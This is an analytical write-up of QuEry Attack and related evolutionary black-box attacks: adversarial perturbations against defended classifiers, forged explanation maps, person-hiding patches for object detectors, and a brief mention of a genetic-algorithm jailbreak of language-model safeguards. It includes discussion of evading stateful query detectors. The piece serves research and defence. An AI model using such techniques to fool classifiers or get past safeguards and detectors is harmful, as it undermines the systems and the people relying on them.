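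The starting point also matters in later evolutionary attacks. Duwe reports a 100% success rate for an evolution strategy that uses only labels, and credits an initial search strategy and automated tuning.

### Defended classifiers

Lapid and colleagues also attacked Inception-v3 behind three defences that alter each picture before the network receives it. All three hinder attacks that follow gradients. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and they used a quality setting of 70 out of 100. Bit-depth reduction rounds every colour value to one of 8 levels. Spatial smoothing, as they describe it, averages each pixel with its neighbours in a window 5 pixels wide.

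At a radius of 6, the results were as follows, with the undefended network in the first row:

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0%, 428 | 99.5%, 276 |
| JPEG compression | 93.5%, 287 | 99.5%, 311 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 96.0%, 72 | 99.5%, 145 |
| Spatial smoothing | 99.0%, 6 | 99.5%, 144 |

These defences mostly made the attack easier. Only JPEG compression on ImageNet raised the median number of queries, and only slightly. Smoothing on CIFAR-10 cut the median from 428 to 6. A doubled query budget may explain part of the rise in success rates on CIFAR-10, but it can't explain the lower medians.

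The likely reason is that the defences degrade the picture itself as well as the attack's changes to it. A 5-pixel window spans about a sixth of the width of a CIFAR-10 picture, and a network trained on sharp images will be less confident about heavily blurred ones. Lapid and colleagues attacked only pictures that the network still classified correctly after the defence, but it may have classified many of those correctly by only a narrow margin. They don't report how many pictures the network misclassified because of the defences alone.

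Rounding can also magnify a change, because a small shift across the midpoint between two levels becomes a jump of a whole level. If colour values are evenly spread, about a third of them are close enough to a midpoint for a shift of 6 steps to cross it.

QuEry Attack gets past these defences, as its design would suggest. Lapid and colleagues didn't run Square Attack or any gradient-based attack against them, so it's unknown whether QuEry Attack does better than its rivals here. All three defences are deterministic, meaning the same picture always gets the same scores. The researchers note that random transformations make an attacker's task harder, but they didn't test any.

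Adversarial training held up better. Lapid and colleagues attacked two adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers. They allowed 84,000 queries on CIFAR-10 and 126,000 on ImageNet. The attack succeeded against the ImageNet network, a WideResNet-50-2, on 98.0% of images at a radius of 12 and 93.5% at a radius of 6. Against the CIFAR-10 network, a WideResNet-70-16, it succeeded on 94.5% at a radius of 18 and 85.0% at a radius of 12. They concluded that QuEry Attack "succeeds at breaking those strongly defended models".

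The radii weaken that conclusion. RobustBench ranks ImageNet networks at a radius of 4 and CIFAR-10 networks at 8, and these two networks were trained for those limits. All four tests therefore allowed changes at least one and a half times as large as the network was built to withstand, and one allowed changes three times as large. At the intended radius, RobustBench's standard set of attacks, which includes Square Attack and white-box methods, fools the CIFAR-10 network on only about a quarter of the pictures it normally classifies correctly, and the ImageNet network on somewhat under half. There are no QuEry Attack results at those radii to compare with these.

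Adversarial training made the attack need more queries, even when the perturbations exceeded the limit used in training. At a radius of 6 on ImageNet, the median rose to 1,187 queries, more than four times the highest median for an undefended network. At a radius of 12 on CIFAR-10, it was 487, compared with at most 96 for undefended networks. The success rates may be a little too high, because Lapid and colleagues reused the 200 pictures from their earlier tests and don't say whether they removed those that the defended networks already got wrong.

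### Transfer between networks

Lapid and colleagues also tested whether pictures that fooled one ImageNet network fooled another. At a radius of 6, 13.5% transferred from Inception-v3 to ResNet-50, 28.5% from ResNet-50 to VGG-16-BN, and 12.5% from VGG-16-BN to Inception-v3. At a radius of 24, the rates were 67%, 90% and 59%. But random stripes fool each of these networks at least half the time at that radius, so much of this transfer may not depend on the network the attack was run on.

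## Did the approach carry over to newer models, live services and other targets?

One reviewer doubted whether QuEry Attack would work beyond the networks it was tested on, according to the reviews published by the journal *Algorithms*. Lapid and colleagues submitted the paper on 13 September 2022, and the journal accepted it on 31 October after three rounds of review. In every round, Reviewer 1 objected that the networks were old. The manuscript called them state of the art, but they came from papers dated 2014 to 2016.

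Lapid and colleagues first changed the description to "commonly used". The reviewer then asked, "is their methodology still working on state of the art models? Maybe not." The team replied that they had built the attack for convolutional networks, whose filters the stripes and squares exploit, and added "convolutional" to the paper's title. They pointed out that many object-detection and image-captioning systems are built on these networks. Vision transformers, a newer design, had overtaken convolutional networks at classification, but the team said they lacked the "huge amounts of data and resources" these needed, and left them to future work. In the third round, the reviewer still called the choice of networks the paper's major weakness.

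The argument about resources is weak. Training a vision transformer takes a lot of data and computing power, but an attacker only has to run one, and developers had already released trained versions for anyone to download. A medium-sized one needs about as much computation per picture as VGG-16, which Lapid and colleagues did attack.

### Vision transformers

The selected publications on Lapid's website include no test of QuEry Attack on a vision transformer or a live service.

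A vision transformer cuts the picture into tiles, often 16 by 16 pixels, turns each tile into a list of numbers, and combines information across the tiles. Andriushchenko and colleagues' proof that squares have room for the most filter positions doesn't apply, because a vision transformer doesn't slide a small filter across the picture. Their other argument, that neighbouring pixels often affect the loss in the same way, might still hold, so squares could work better than scattered pixels. There is less reason to expect one-pixel-wide stripes, which account for much of QuEry Attack's speed, to fool a vision transformer within a few tries.

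The closest test in the group's later work is in *Patch of Invisibility* (Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper, 2023). The paper attacked five object detectors, networks that draw boxes around the things in a photograph, and ran Square Attack for comparison. Four of the detectors are convolutional, and the fifth, L-DETR, feeds the output of a convolutional network into a transformer. The paper measured average precision, a score out of 100 for how well a detector finds people. The attacker tries to lower this score.

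Square Attack lowered the score of Tiny-YOLOv3, a convolutional detector, from 100 to 43.9. An evolution strategy that changed pixels without a square pattern lowered it only to 77.7. The squares had almost no advantage on L-DETR, where Square Attack lowered the score from 95.4 to 86.3 and the evolution strategy lowered it to 87.7.

This is only weak evidence that squares exploit convolution. Square Attack also had little effect on SSD-L, a convolutional detector, whose score fell from 72.4 to 62.8. Two white-box attacks lowered L-DETR's score only to about 86, while the team's own black-box attack lowered it to 57.3, even though white-box attacks should do at least as well as black-box ones. The team ran Square Attack and the white-box attacks at their default settings, which may have suited L-DETR poorly.

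### Live services

Reviewer 1 also asked whether the attack could efficiently fool Google Images, TinEye or Yandex, and doubted that it could. Lapid and colleagues replied that they were working on this and hoped to report findings "in the near future".

These search engines would be awkward targets because they mainly return matching pictures and web pages, and QuEry Attack can't compute a fitness without scores for the labels. A paid classification service is a more natural target, but its operator can withhold scores too. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, note that a defender can easily counter score-based attacks by cutting off some of the scores or adding noise to them. Noise would particularly disrupt QuEry Attack's large tournaments, because the candidate whose score it improved most would often win.

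Price is a smaller obstacle. At Clarifai's 2018 rate, the 276 queries that QuEry Attack typically needed for the hardest undefended ImageNet network it attacked would cost about 66 cents. The full budget of 84,000 queries would cost about 200 dollars.

The risk of being caught is a bigger problem, because the attack submits many versions of one picture, which few ordinary customers do. Stateful detection systems store earlier queries and check them for this pattern, and an operator who finds it can suspend the account.

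Lee and colleagues' detector first rounds the colour values of each new picture coarsely, compares small pieces of it with pieces of earlier pictures, and groups the pictures that match. Once a group contains 15 pictures, the detector tests whether each score is related to the ones before it. Scores in an attack usually are, because the attacker bases new queries on earlier answers. A security camera also produces many similar pictures, but Lee and colleagues expect their scores to show no such pattern.

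To test the detector, they hid the first 50 queries of each attack among 5,000 unrelated pictures and 2,000 camera stills. They ran five attacks, including Square Attack, on 20 pictures each. On average, the detector identified an attack within 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. Its detection rate for Square Attack was 100% on both datasets. Across the five attacks on ImageNet, about 6% of the queries it flagged did not come from an attack, compared with 42% for Blacklight, an older detector that only compares pictures.

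Lee and colleagues didn't test QuEry Attack, so their averages may not apply to it. The attack's first generation is 70 versions of the same picture, which the detector's first step should group together. But the second step might not flag them, because the stripes are random and none of these queries depends on an earlier answer. Lee and colleagues designed that step to let through copies of one picture with random noise added, which look much the same to the detector. The scores should show a pattern only from the second generation, when selection begins. Blacklight doesn't have this gap, but most of its false alarms came from harmless camera stills.

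Even a detector that caught QuEry Attack after 45 queries would stop only some attacks. On the undefended ImageNet networks, the typical attack took at least 77 queries at a radius of 6, so the detector would catch it before it succeeded. At a radius of 12, the typical attack took at most 22 queries, so it would succeed before being detected.

### Forging explanations

The group's next attack targeted explanation maps, which some systems produce alongside a label to show how much each pixel contributed to the result. A doctor might use one to check whether a diagnosis rests on the right part of a scan. *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper, 2022) introduced AttaXAI, which alters a picture so that it keeps its label but gets the explanation map of a different picture.

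AttaXAI uses an evolution strategy that samples noisy versions of the picture. Its fitness, where lower is better, is

$$\text{fitness}(\hat{x}) = \alpha\,\|g(\hat{x}) - m\| + \beta\,\|f(\hat{x}) - f(x)\|$$

Here *g* gives a picture's explanation map, *f* gives the classifier's scores, and *m* is the map the attacker wants. The first term measures how far the altered picture's map is from *m*, and the second measures how far its scores have moved from the original scores. The weights α and β balance the two.

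The attack by Vitrack Tamam and colleagues needs the scores and the explanation map for every query, which is more than QuEry Attack requires. They allowed 50,000 queries per picture and tested five explanation methods on convolutional networks trained on ImageNet or CIFAR-100, using 100 random pairs of pictures for each combination. Every altered picture kept its label, and its explanation map came to resemble the target map.

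They concluded that maps made from plain gradients were the easiest to forge and that guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients, was the hardest. But on Inception-v3, guided backpropagation was one of the two easiest.

AttaXAI sets no limit on how far the picture can change, and its fitness function doesn't penalise distance from the original. On VGG-16 with ImageNet, the mean squared change to the picture grew from 0.010 after 10,000 queries to 0.033 after 50,000. In many runs the explanation map stopped getting closer to its target after about 25,000 queries, so the remaining queries often changed the picture further for little gain. Vitrack Tamam and colleagues also observed that a map numerically closer to the target didn't always look more convincing.

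### Hiding people from detectors

The attack in *Patch of Invisibility* hides people from object detectors by placing a small printed-looking image, called a patch, on their clothing. The same patch has to work in many photographs, whereas QuEry Attack computes a new alteration for each picture.

Lapid and colleagues made the patch with a generator, a network already trained to turn a list of 120 numbers into a realistic picture, and used an evolution strategy to search for the numbers. Evolving these numbers instead of the patch's pixels makes the search space far smaller, and the patches look more like ordinary pictures. In a survey of 40 people, the team's three patches averaged 72% for naturalness, compared with 60% and 15% for patches from two earlier methods.

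The attacker needs the detector's confidence scores, which the team acknowledge some services may not provide. They allowed every black-box attack in the comparison 110,000 queries, but their pseudocode averages each patch's score over a set of photographs. If a query means one patch, the detector has to process many more photographs than the number of queries.

The tests compare evolution with random search in the same space, a comparison missing from the QuEry Attack paper. The table gives the lowest average precision each method reached, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

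| Detector | No attack | Random search, pixels | Evolution strategy, pixels | Random search, generator | Evolution strategy, generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-YOLOv3 | 100.0 | 79.6 | 77.7 | 68.2 | 23.2 |
| Tiny-YOLOv4 | 93.0 | 79.6 | 77.9 | 67.1 | 16.3 |
| YOLOv5s | 94.0 | 73.6 | 71.8 | 53.5 | 28.6 |
| SSD-L | 72.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 61.9 | 37.2 |
| L-DETR | 95.4 | 88.7 | 87.7 | 87.0 | 57.3 |

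The evolution strategy beat random search by less than 2 points on every detector when the search adjusted pixels, but by 25 to 51 points when it adjusted the generator's numbers. Evolution seems to help much more when there are few numbers to adjust and each affects the whole picture.

Lapid and colleagues tried eight settings of their own attack and only two of the random search, which favours their method. But even the worst of the eight beat random search on every detector, so the extra settings can't explain the whole gap. Their attack was also an evolution strategy without crossover, so the result doesn't show whether crossover helps QuEry Attack.

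They also write that their attack beat both white-box attacks on YOLOv5s. Their own figures contradict this, because one white-box attack reached 25.6, below the evolved patch's 28.6.

It is less clear how well the patches work in the physical world. *A Melting Pot of Evolution and Learning* (Sipper, Elyasaf and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the group's own work, reports that printed patches concealed people in real-world tests but gives no figures. A later version of *Patch of Invisibility* presents only digital tests and leaves real-world ones to future work.

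### What the later attacks kept

*Open Sesame* (2023), by Lapid, Ron Langberg and Sipper, returned to a genetic algorithm to attack the safeguards of large language models. Like QuEry Attack, it needed no access to the model's gradients.

AttaXAI, *Patch of Invisibility* and *Open Sesame* build on QuEry Attack mainly by keeping its premise. All three assume an attacker who can't see inside the model, and all search by evolution. None uses the stripes and squares that account for much of QuEry Attack's success. AttaXAI and *Patch of Invisibility* also drop crossover, and their only population is a fresh set of samples each round.

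Part of the original argument for QuEry Attack also doesn't apply to those two attacks, because their evolution strategies follow an estimated gradient, which gradient masking could mislead.

Not all of Lapid's later attacks are black-box. The publication list on Lapid's website includes a 2023 attack on image captioning that assumes partial knowledge of the model.

The group was interested in evolutionary algorithms before it worked on attacks. In another project published in 2022, Lapid and Sipper evolved activation functions, the simple formulas that a network's neurons apply to their inputs. As Sipper and colleagues describe it, the algorithm kept three populations of formulas, one each for the input, hidden and output layers. It took one formula from each population and evaluated the three together in a network. They tested the algorithm on four collections of small images, including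 MNIST, and concluded that it was good at finding useful formulas.

Work on the attack was under way by then. On 7 April 2022, Sipper created the code repository for Attackar, Lapid and colleagues' early version of QuEry Attack. He last updated it on 9 June, two months before the QuEry Attack preprint.

### From attack to detection

According to Lapid's website, Lapid completed a doctorate under Sipper at Ben-Gurion University in 2024 and is now a staff AI security researcher at the American financial software company Intuit. Lapid's stated research aim is to develop attacks that expose weaknesses in neural networks and to design defences against them.

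The later publications support this, since several are about detecting attacks. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) proposes detectors that can withstand attackers who adapt to them. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2025) presents a way to detect adversarial examples without training on particular attacks, and *Don't Lag, RAG* (2025) presents a way to detect adversarial patches without any training.

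Another paper from 2024 uses explanations to spot attacks on deepfake detectors. This is surprising because Vitrack Tamam and colleagues had said that their AttaXAI results raised questions about defences based on explanations. The defence and those results are compatible if the defender keeps the explanations private, because AttaXAI has to see the explanation map after every query.

QuEry Attack itself has had little uptake. Ben-Gurion University's page for the paper lists 7 citations in Scopus, a database of academic publications. Some may come from Lapid's own group, whose papers on AttaXAI and *Patch of Invisibility* both cite it.

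In 2023, Lapid and colleagues entered the attack for the Humies, annual prizes for results from evolutionary computation that rival human work. They claimed that it met three of the eight criteria, two of them on the grounds that it outperformed earlier attacks. The judges chose eight finalists from 19 entries and gave four of them prizes, according to SIGEvolution, a newsletter for researchers in the field (*Volume 16, Issue 3*, 2023). The Humies' list of entries, *Human-Competitive Awards 2004 – Present*, marks all eight finalists, and QuEry Attack isn't one of them.
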